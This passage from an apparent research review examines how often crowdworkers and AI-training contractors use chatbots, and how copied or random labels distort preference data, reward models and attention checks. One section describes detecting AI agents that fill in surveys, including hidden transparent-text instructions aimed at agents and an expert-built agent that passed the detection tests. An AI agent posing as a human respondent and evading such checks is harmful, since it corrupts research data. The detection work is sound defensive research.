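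The most common reason for using AI was needing help to express one's thoughts. Many people also said they used it when the instructions were unclear. This fits Krosnick's view that difficult questions encourage shortcuts, although some of these people may have been trying to answer properly. Those who never used a chatbot often said that it would be cheating or would harm the research. People who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using chatbots, so chatbots may affect some groups' answers more than others'.

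A more recent survey produced a much lower figure. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They directly asked 504 of them whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11% said yes.

The other 1,996 answered through a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Each participant sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some lists also include the sensitive statement, and the difference between the average counts with and without it gives the share of people for whom it is true. The estimate was 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 19%. This was not significantly higher than the 11% from the direct question, so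 there is no clear sign that people were hiding their use out of embarrassment.

Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap between these figures and the 34%. Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked about help with open-ended answers. Someone who had used AI only to polish a few sentences might report that, but not think of it as using AI to "help complete" a study. The samples may also have differed.

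### Chat histories matched to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues then checked what workers had actually done. They recruited Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had already donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. These workers also uploaded their Prolific records, which show when each submission began and ended. The usable records covered 712,930 submissions by 408 people to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

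The researchers first looked for ChatGPT messages that workers had sent while a task was open, and found them in 12,564 submissions (1.76%). Some of these messages had nothing to do with the task, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge from the exchanges whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for. Help with editing or translating an answer the worker had already written did not count. The lead author also coded 100 of the submissions by hand, and the kappa between the two sets of judgements was 0.76.

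By this measure, 7,100 submissions were LLM-assisted, or 1.0% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%). The rate did not detectably increase over more than three years.

Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. Both figures can be true because the average worker had completed about 1,750 submissions, and using ChatGPT on one of them was enough to be counted in the 68%. Only 13.5% of workers had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

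The 1% figure is also more reliable than the 68%. Even if ChatGPT had helped with every submission during which a worker messaged it, the rate would have been only 1.76%. But a single misjudged exchange among thousands of submissions could wrongly add a worker to the 68%.

Even so, the 68% is much higher than what workers reported about themselves. About 63% of Prolific workers in a follow-up to the survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, that would be about 43% of all workers (0.63 × 0.68 = 0.43), three to four times as many as the survey suggested. Some workers may have forgotten asking ChatGPT a question two years earlier, or not counted it as help. The people who donated their records may also have differed from other weekly users.

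#### A few heavy users

The top 5% (21 people) made 64% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged between six and seven. Without the 21 heaviest users, the overall rate would have been 0.4%. These 21 made a far smaller share of all submissions, so the number of studies they completed does not fully explain their share of the assisted ones.

Most workers who used ChatGPT seem to have asked for help with particular questions rather than whole studies. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time spent on the study.

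Workers used ChatGPT for more than writing. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% involved bounded responses, such as choices, ratings or short exact answers, and 57.5% involved free text, with some involving both. ChatGPT contributed to opinions, evaluations or personal information in 55% of cases and to tests of knowledge, comprehension or reasoning in 52%. Workers may therefore use chatbots even in a study that consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

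Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 61 cases, the researchers could confirm from the worker's exchange with ChatGPT that the study had banned AI. Requesters had made a payment decision on 60 of these and approved them all. They may still have noticed the AI use. Xu and Malkin, for instance, paid all their participants whether or not they suspected them of using a chatbot. But a worker who only wanted to be paid risked little by breaking the rules.

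#### How far the 1% figure can be trusted

The rate stays far below 30% after adjusting for either of two limitations in the data. First, the histories cover only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. If they had used those services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the rate would have been about 2%. Second, the sample left out people who seldom or never use ChatGPT. If those people never used it on a study, and everyone completed the same number of studies, the rate for Prolific as a whole would have been about 0.6%.

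Selection bias is harder to correct for, because someone who regularly breaks the rules has a good reason not to share the evidence. Sehgal and colleagues point out that people donated their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, and that those who refused to share those records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. But only 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study completed it and donated their chats, and the people who used chatbots most on studies may have dropped out then. Donors could also have deleted embarrassing conversations beforehand.

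The result applies to one platform, which Sehgal and colleagues describe as among the best for data quality, and the records stop in February 2026. Within those limits, this is the strongest evidence on how often crowdworkers use chatbots, because it covers a wide range of tasks and does not depend on workers' memories or on guesses about whether a chatbot wrote a text.

The main estimates measure quite different things:

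| Study | What the researchers counted | Platform and task | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries, nearly all from different workers | Mechanical Turk, summarising | Text classifier, compared with paste logs | 33–46% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Workers who had ever done it | Prolific, open-ended survey questions | Self-report | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Workers with at least one assisted written answer | Mechanical Turk, survey on privacy | Paste logs and other signs | Over 80% |
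| Xu and Malkin | Workers with at least one assisted written answer | Prolific, same survey | Paste logs and other signs | Under 10% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Workers who had ever done it | Prolific, any study | Self-report | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever done it | Prolific, any study | Chat histories | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Prolific, any study | Chat histories | 1.0% |

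The high figures for particular tasks could be right even though the average is low. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) rates text-heavy tasks as the highest risk, with reported use approaching one third. Most Prolific studies may give workers much less reason to use a chatbot.

### Surveys completed by AI agents

A worker who occasionally asks a chatbot a question still does most of the task, but an AI agent could do all of it, and one person could in principle run many agents at once. The political scientist Sean Westwood drew attention to this risk in 2025 by building an agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed his quality checks.

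Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey, as Westwood's agent did, is much easier than operating unnoticed on a real platform. An agent on Prolific would also need an account, a believable history and a way past the platform's checks on identity and devices. One of the article's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they are not neutral, but the distinction is sensible. An agent's ability to complete a survey does not show how many agents are doing so.

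Two studies published in 2026 looked for AI agents in practice. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% on any other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older, simpler bots than of language models.

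Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon is a researcher at Prolific and that the study used Prolific's own detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. However, the AI surveys came from only five systems, which each completed the survey 25 times, so the trial provides little evidence about other kinds of agents.

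Gordon and colleagues also found that differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had an effect several times larger than agents or people using chatbots did. Platforms that recruit participants directly did best. Prolific is one of these, so the company benefits from that conclusion too.

In the second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 possible tests for AI into a survey. They kept the five that commercial AI agents often failed but people taking the survey in person rarely did. One checks for unnatural typing or pasting. Another uses questions that a model can answer but very few people can. Two contain instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person cannot see. The fifth is reCAPTCHA, a widely used tool for spotting bots.

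The researchers then counted how many respondents on each of seven platforms failed at least one of the five tests:

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
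| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The figures in the table include agents and some, but not all, of the people who use chatbots. Someone who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT may fail the typing test, and someone who looks up an answer may fail the impossible-question test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that people who use a model to improve their own answers may pass every test.

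Agents could also have escaped detection. The tests caught every agent built by six experts who had not seen the survey. A seventh expert, who had full access to the tests, built an agent that passed all four tests it faced, which did not include reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that few people would run such an agent for money, at least at those prices.

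The two studies' results are closer than they look from the headline figures. Both found by far the most problems on Mechanical Turk, and in the second, Prolific's failure rate of 6.0% was not significantly different from the 2.4% among people tested in person. The second study had only 200 respondents, too few to rule out that agents make up a few per cent of Prolific's participants. Still, it provides some support for Gordon and colleagues' result from outside the company.

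### Contractors who train commercial models

Contractors who label data for AI companies may work for weeks on long, difficult items, unlike people taking short surveys. The evidence on their use of chatbots comes from journalists.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reports on contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for their work, and two of the three people said others had lost their jobs for doing so. One claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

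One of the contractors admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said it bans using language models to complete projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

Reviewers decide who has broken the rules largely by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to use automatic detectors, which the internal guidance describes as unreliable. So some dismissed contractors may have written everything themselves, and some who used chatbots more carefully may still be working.

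New Scientist also interviewed people who train AI models, and HuffPost Greece summarised their accounts in 2026. A worker called "Alice" said that chatbot use was widespread, even though every company she had worked for had clear rules against it. She thought only the most careless workers got caught, because anyone could tell a chatbot to avoid its usual patterns. She blamed the chatbot use on low pay and insecure contracts.

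"Bob" used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His employer's software took screenshots of workers' screens at random moments, and these sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab. "Carol" began by using a model to check that her work followed the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through one. By the time of the interview, she was using one model to help invent scenarios and another to help create the files to go with them.

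Carol's account shows that low effort can be hard to tell from an attempt to avoid mistakes. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

These reports show that some contractors use language models on commercial training data, but not what share of them do. The journalists spoke to a handful of people, several of whom had used AI themselves, and none of the companies published figures. Even a count of dismissals would not give the rate, because it also depends on how many users the reviewers catch. A company that dismissed 200 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI could have had close to 200 users if its reviewers caught nearly all of them, or about 2,000 if they caught one in ten.

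### What is known about labelling itself

None of these studies gives a separate rate for labelling. Sehgal and colleagues came closest, because their classifier had a category for evaluation and annotation, defined as rating, classifying, comparing or judging material supplied in the task. But they reported this category combined with personal information and attitudes, so labelling could account for anywhere from almost none to more than half of the assisted submissions. The study also doesn't report how many of the 712,930 submissions were for labelling tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate.

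The figure for bounded responses shows that workers ask chatbots for answers they could give with a click. Some of those answers were probably labels, but bounded responses also include quiz answers, calculations and survey ratings.

The incentive to use a chatbot probably varies widely between labelling tasks. Deciding whether a tweet is offensive takes a few seconds, and copying it into ChatGPT would usually take longer, so an annotator who only wanted to save time would do better to guess. Comparing two long answers about tax law and writing a justification is much more like the summarising task, and a chatbot could save several minutes.

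Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more. This fits the pattern but supports it only weakly, because a longer task gives a worker more opportunities to consult ChatGPT, and consulting it also makes the task take longer.

Most of the methods behind the published estimates would also miss much of the chatbot use in labelling. A text classifier has no text to classify if the annotator only selects an option. A paste log will be empty if the annotator shows a chatbot a screenshot of the item and clicks on the answer it gives. Chat histories can reveal this use, but requesters do not normally have access to them.

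The rate of language model use per submission could also differ greatly from the rate per label. In the hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets. If an annotator used ChatGPT during such a task, it might have influenced one label or all of them.

The concentration of chatbot use among a few workers matters more when each annotator does a lot of work. Suppose that one worker in 20 is a heavy chatbot user, in line with the donated histories, and that a requester hires 20 annotators at random to label 1,000 items each. The chance that none of the 20 is a heavy user is 36%, the chance that exactly one is is 38%, and the chance that two or more are is 26%. If heavy users use a chatbot for every item, 5% of the labels in the dataset will be LLM-assisted with one heavy user and 10% with two.

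## What careless and model-written labels do to a dataset

Extra votes can largely correct the mistakes of annotators who click at random, because those mistakes are independent. Annotators who use the same chatbot or shortcut tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less. The harm from copying also depends on what the requester wanted to measure.

### Random and copied labels on the same pair

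Suppose that 80% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of all labels are random. Half of the random labels go to A, so A's share of all labels is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of labels that favour A. The gap that a reward model learns therefore falls from 1.39 to 1.05, though A still ranks first.

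Random clicking alone can't reverse a preference. If a share *q* of the labels is random, A's expected share is

0.5 + (1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.5)

so the lead over 50% shrinks but never changes sign. Extra votes can make up for much of the loss. With three careful votes, the majority picks A 90% of the time. If 20% of labels are random, that falls to 83%, but five votes bring it back to 89%.

Copying a model can reverse the majority preference. Suppose that 55% of careful annotators prefer A, and that 20% of the labels come from people who copy a model that picks B. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 44%, and B wins. If *p* is the share of careful annotators who prefer A, B wins once the copied share of labels exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). That threshold is about 9% for this pair and 37.5% for the clearer pair, where *p* is 0.8. Once the copied share is above the threshold, collecting more votes per pair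 makes a majority for B more certain. The arithmetic is the same if B is the longer answer and the 20% come from people who always choose the longer answer, without using a chatbot.

The two kinds of bad label also affect agreement differently. The table gives A's share of the labels and the chance that two labels for the same pair match:

| Labels | Clear pair: A's share | Clear pair: labels match | Close pair: A's share | Close pair: labels match |
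|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 68.0% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 20% random | 74% | 61.5% | 54% | 50.3% |
| 20% copied from a model that picks A | 84% | 73.1% | 64% | 53.9% |
| 20% copied from a model that picks B | 64% | 53.9% | 44% | 50.7% |

Random labels always lower agreement. Labels copied from a model lower it when the model's label differs from a clear majority, but raise it when the two match. On the close pair, copying B changes the winner but barely changes agreement, so a requester who monitors agreement would not notice the problem. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in its model of crowdwork, where answers that take no effort can correlate more strongly than careful ones.

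Majority voting gives copied labels disproportionate influence. If 30% of workers copy the same model and each item gets three votes, copied votes form the majority on about 22% of items (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). Another 44% of items have one copied vote, which decides the result whenever the two careful workers disagree. On the close pair, the majority would pick B 67% of the time, compared with 43% if everyone were careful.

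These examples assume that everyone who copies gets the same answer. Workers use different chatbots, but this may not make their labels much more independent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared labels for harmful social media posts about US elections and found that models consistently agreed with one another more than human annotators did.

### Training on random labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preference labels with random choices from a seven-point scale, much as careless clicking would, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested how often the model gave the better answer a higher score on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. Average accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. With entirely random labels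 it was 53%, close to chance.

With half the labels random, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% on safety questions, but from 80% to 62% on reasoning questions. Reasoning accuracy was higher, at 72%, with three quarters of the labels random, so individual figures probably vary a good deal between training runs. The researchers also tested only their own training method, which accounts for how strongly annotators prefer an answer, and standard methods may be less robust.

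In another test, the researchers moved labels one step on the scale, which made almost no difference even when they moved every label. They call this noise "systematic", but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the result doesn't show what happens when annotators share a bias.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. A random click between two answers matches the original label half the time, so reversing 10% of the labels is equivalent to random clicking on 20% of items. At that level, the models' accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for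 the larger one. Those rates are equivalent to random clicking on roughly one third and two thirds of items. This broadly matches the worked example, in which the gap shrinks but the ranking stays the same.

A smaller gap can still matter when developers use the reward model. Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the best answer, and then scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The picks got worse as Wu reversed more labels, and they were no better than random choices when half were reversed, which makes the labels pure noise. Yet every reward model scored its own picks higher when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

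The scores from the model trained on pure noise still correlated with answer length, at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. The reversed labels contained no information about preferences, so this tendency presumably came from the model itself or the way Wu trained it. Random labels may therefore leave a reward model more dependent on superficial features, even if no annotator cares about length.

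When Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to judge pairs from the dataset, they agreed with its original labels only 56% of the time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding noise to data that already contained a lot of error or real disagreement.

Wrong labels appear to harm direct preference optimisation more than they harm the training of a reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that its performance drops rapidly as the share of reversed labels rises. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, also found a steady decline, but they largely prevented it by weighting each label by its estimated reliability. Their method keeps most labels at full weight, gives less weight to those that conflict with the partly trained model's predictions, and can reverse a label when the conflict is strong. When they added errors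 by reversing 10% to 30% of the labels, the chatbot trained with this method still did better than one trained in the ordinary way on labels with no added errors.

This method does not reliably identify which individual labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a single label. Suppose that a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, and that you know the true gap *d* between the two answers' scores. The best possible guess about whether someone reversed the label is still wrong with probability

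1 / (1 + exp(|*d*|))

This is 20% for the pair that careful people split 80 to 20, and 45% for the 55–45 pair, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

The theoretical guarantees also require the first round of training to move the model roughly in the right direction. If many annotators share a bias, the model may learn it in that round, and the method could then give less weight to the careful annotators who disagree. Luo and colleagues tested reversed labels but not copied ones, so they haven't shown whether this happens.

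### When the errors share a direction

Wu also compared errors on close pairs with errors on clear ones. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as pure noise did (44%). Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed it on only 23%. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do the most harm.

However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator who guesses gets half of them right. The experiment therefore overstates the harm from annotators who guess on hard items. It is a better guide to what would happen if many annotators copied a model that disagreed with people about those items.

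An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this reading. The researchers drew 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third differed from their noiseless versions. Most of these errors would also have fallen on close pairs. But the better answer was always the more likely label, and learning followed the same mathematical trend as with noiseless labels, though a little less closely. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the arithmetic of random and copied votes.

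*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory. It argues that a reward model will learn any error that consistently favours certain features of an answer, such as particular wording, and that more data will not reliably remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines one such bias, chatbots' tendency to agree with users. It assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, and traces the bias to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure to learn them.

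None of this work trained a chatbot on preference labels that workers had copied from another chatbot. There are good reasons to expect a shared bias, but nobody has measured how much it would affect a finished chatbot.

### What annotators do with a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides direct evidence that model suggestions change people's labels, from an experiment with 410 annotators on Prolific. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could choose from 20 labels for each excerpt, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and five people labelled each one. A control group worked alone. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that mentioned AI, or already highlighted in the form.

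In the control group, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40%. It was between 81% and 87% among annotators who saw the suggestions, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. For labels that all five annotators chose, the overlap rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and it rose most when the suggestions were already highlighted.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded from the data. The control group gave the label "Basing decisions on data", for people who cited this as a reason for their choice about vaccination, to 4 excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions gave it to 19. This moved it from the least common personal motive to tied for second most common.

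These annotators do not seem to have been rushing. They spent more time on each excerpt than the control group (with plain-text suggestions, 78 seconds compared with 54), although they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and failed simple questions about the material no more often. Some may have learned from the suggestions or noticed themes they would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct answers, so they could not tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

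Whatever the reason for the change, it makes the labels unsuitable for testing the model that supplied the suggestions, because the test would partly compare the model with its own output. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels but 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The score for another model, Llama, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The same problem arises when a developer tests a chatbot against labels from workers who consulted it.

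In this experiment, the researchers openly offered suggestions for every item. If only a few workers on a platform consult a chatbot, the overall change will be much smaller. But workers who use a chatbot against the rules may examine its answers less carefully than these annotators did.

### More uniform answers

Free text shows the same loss of variety. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared people's answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers the researchers generated using a language model. The generated answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. A dataset full of such answers could make people's attitudes appear kinder and less divided than they are.

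Xu and Malkin found similar differences in their survey about drones and privacy. Suspected chatbot answers were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for other answers. They were longer (typically 31 words instead of 12) and covered more themes, but expressed those themes in similar ways. They were also less likely to include some common human requests. For example, 11% of suspected chatbot users wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with about 30% of other participants.

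Suspected chatbot users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions significantly differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had chosen these answers or the participants had clicked carelessly. Only 67% of suspected users passed a simple comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others, which suggests that at least some suspected users chose their answers themselves.

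The platform is another possible explanation. According to the rates Xu and Malkin report, about 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the other participants came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between two platforms. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of the similar answers may have come from people working together or from one person with several accounts. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* avoids this problem because its researchers generated the text themselves.

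Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, a more extreme loss of variety in which rare content gradually disappears. Later experiments found that models can largely avoid collapse if developers keep the original human data and add synthetic data to it, although the synthetic data may still be less useful. A labelling dataset with some answers copied from a model is closer to this mixed case, so a bias shared by those answers is a more immediate concern than collapse.

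### Tasks on which models may do better

Some copied labels are probably better than the ones the worker would have chosen alone. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using texts from 14 political science studies. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage contains negative campaigning or concerns fiscal policy. For each study, 13 language models and three human coders applied the same written rules to 100 texts.

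The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

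Nakamura and colleagues then recruited 165 American crowdworkers through CloudResearch Connect. Each worked on one task and labelled 20 texts, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. To limit chatbot use, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots. The crowdworkers agreed with the human coders less than the models did, on both the easier and the harder tasks. A crowdworker who copied a good model's answers on such a task might well have produced labels closer to the human coders' labels.

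The three coders were the authors, all PhD students with political science training. They did not practise the tasks or discuss difficult cases, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, using a template based on research into prompting, so the rules may suit a language model better than a crowdworker new to the task.

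Unclear rules seem to have caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models had an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with those coders. Models also had the most trouble with texts that people disagreed on. On the easier tasks, they matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on 66% when those two disagreed. Copying a model's answer therefore changes little on a clear text, but if several workers copy the same answer on an ambiguous text, they can hide a disagreement that would have helped the requester see that the instructions needed improvement.

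### When copying defeats the purpose

If an item has a correct answer that the requester can check, it matters little who supplied it. For example, the species of bird in a photograph is the same whether a person or a model names it. A model's help might even have prevented some well-known mistakes. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) describes a chatbot conversation in a published safety dataset that gives step-by-step instructions for making a petrol bomb. An annotator had rated the conversation as rarely harmful.

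Even on factual items, the requester loses the benefit of independent votes when annotators copy a model. Suppose a requester pays three annotators who all copy the same model's answers, and the model is right 95% of the time. Their majority vote is also right 95% of the time, so paying for the second and third votes gains nothing. This is still more accurate than three independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, whose majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But the copied votes also agree when the model is wrong, so there is no disagreement to prompt the requester to check those items.

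Preference labels are different, because they should also show how divided people are. Copying a language model's answers distorts this division even if the model always picks the answer most people prefer. On the 55–45 pair, copying the model's choice of A for 20% of labels raises A's share from 55% to 64%. The score gap a reward model learns then almost triples, from 0.20 to 0.58.

The same applies to judgements about offence and morality. Suppose a joke offends 30% of people and a requester wants to measure that share. A model that answers "not offensive" matches the majority, but if a third of annotators copy it, the measured share falls to 20%. If the people who are offended belong mostly to one group, the dataset will understate that group's objections. The requester also cannot look up the correct answer to a moral question on which people disagree.

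Copying a chatbot's answers also distorts human baselines, which measure how well people do on a test that developers give to models. If people working alone would score 70% and a chatbot scores 90%, a baseline in which 30% of participants copy the chatbot will be 76%, so the developer will underestimate the difference between people and the chatbot.

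## Attention checks

Many requesters add attention checks to their tasks and remove people who fail. They assume that those people also answered the real items carelessly, and that the people who passed did not.

### Five kinds of check

The simplest check is an instructed answer, such as an item among the ordinary ones that reads "Choose −2 for this item". Rettig and Blom (2024) give a survey version: "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'". In *ConVAWG* (2026), a message quoted one line of a conversation and told annotators to tick the box beside it. Someone who clicks without looking will usually fail such a check. But the *ConVAWG* message began with the words "ATTENTION CHECK", so an annotator could pass by reading it and skimming everything else.

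A hidden instruction is harder to spot. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, showed people a screen that appeared to ask which sports they did. The long text above the options included an instruction to ignore the question and click on the title. In the wool task, the requester could put an instruction to choose "Response 1 is much better" in the last of Response 2's eight steps. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar check in a task where people rated how assertive explanations sounded. One explanation included an instruction to rate it 6. Hidden instructions test whether someone reads a long text to the end, which preference labelling often requires. But an annotator who has already noticed the hot rinse may stop reading there, choose the right response and still fail the check.

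Another attention check is an absurd statement that people must agree or disagree with, such as "I have labelled a billion items today", placed between two real items. *Perception of Digital Privacy Protection* (2024) gives the example of asking whether it is correct that 2 plus 3 equals 17. Absurd statements catch people who agree by default. But someone who clicks at random passes a yes-or-no version half the time, and someone who answers "no" to everything always passes.

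Comprehension questions test whether people took in the content. For example, once the two answers about wool have disappeared from the screen, the annotator might have to say which one recommended a hot rinse. The explanation-rating task included questions like this and did not let people look back. Performance on these questions depends on memory and language skills as well as attention. The questions also can't show whether an annotator who noticed the hot rinse considered it when choosing a response.

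Finally, the requester can repeat an item and compare the two answers. For *ImageNet-D* (2024), a set of images for testing image recognition, workers saw two images twice in each task of up to 20, and the researchers discarded their answers if either pair didn't match. This check misses anyone who is careless in a consistent way, for example by always choosing the longer answer. It also works better for labelling objects in photographs than for judging preferences. If people favour the same chatbot answer only 68% of the time, as in the small Prolific retest, a rule that required two matching repeats would reject about 54% of them (1 − 0.68²).

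Requesters often combine several kinds of attention check. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated the offensiveness of tweets in batches of 40 questions. Each batch included one question with an instructed answer, two repeated tweets and two gold questions, whose correct labels the requester already knew. The researchers dropped every batch with at least two mistakes on these five items, which removed 12% of the data.

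### How many people fail

Failure rates vary widely with the check and the people taking it. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalysed two published survey experiments. The first, by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), had four checks that looked like ordinary questions. One appeared to ask for people's favourite colour but told them to select both red and green. In the second, by Guess and colleagues, people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions about them.

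| Check | Who took it | Share who failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction on screen | 213 students | 46% | Oppenheimer and colleagues |
| Hidden instruction on paper, unsupervised | 87 students with no plans to study psychology | 28.7% | Oppenheimer and colleagues |
| Hidden instruction on paper, supervised | 57 similar students | 14.0% | Oppenheimer and colleagues |
| Instruction to ignore an ordinary question | 376 members of an online panel | 19% to 31% on each of four | Nakamura and Imai |
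| Simple check such as "2 plus 3 equals 17" | Respondents to a privacy survey | 14% | *Perception of Digital Privacy Protection* |
| Comprehension question | 2,454 Americans | About 18% on each of three | Nakamura and Imai |

The difference between supervised and unsupervised students supports the view that hidden instructions partly measure effort. A third, unsupervised group, who were considering a psychology degree and presumably cared more about the research, had a failure rate of 17.5%.

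Passing one attention check only moderately predicts passing another. The correlations between the four checks in the 2014 experiment ranged from 0.41 to 0.47. For example, 81% of people passed the colour check, 81% passed a check about their current feelings, and the correlation between the two was 0.44. These figures imply that 89% of those who passed the colour check also passed the feelings check, as did 45% of those who failed it. A requester who used only the colour check would therefore have removed many people who passed the feelings check.

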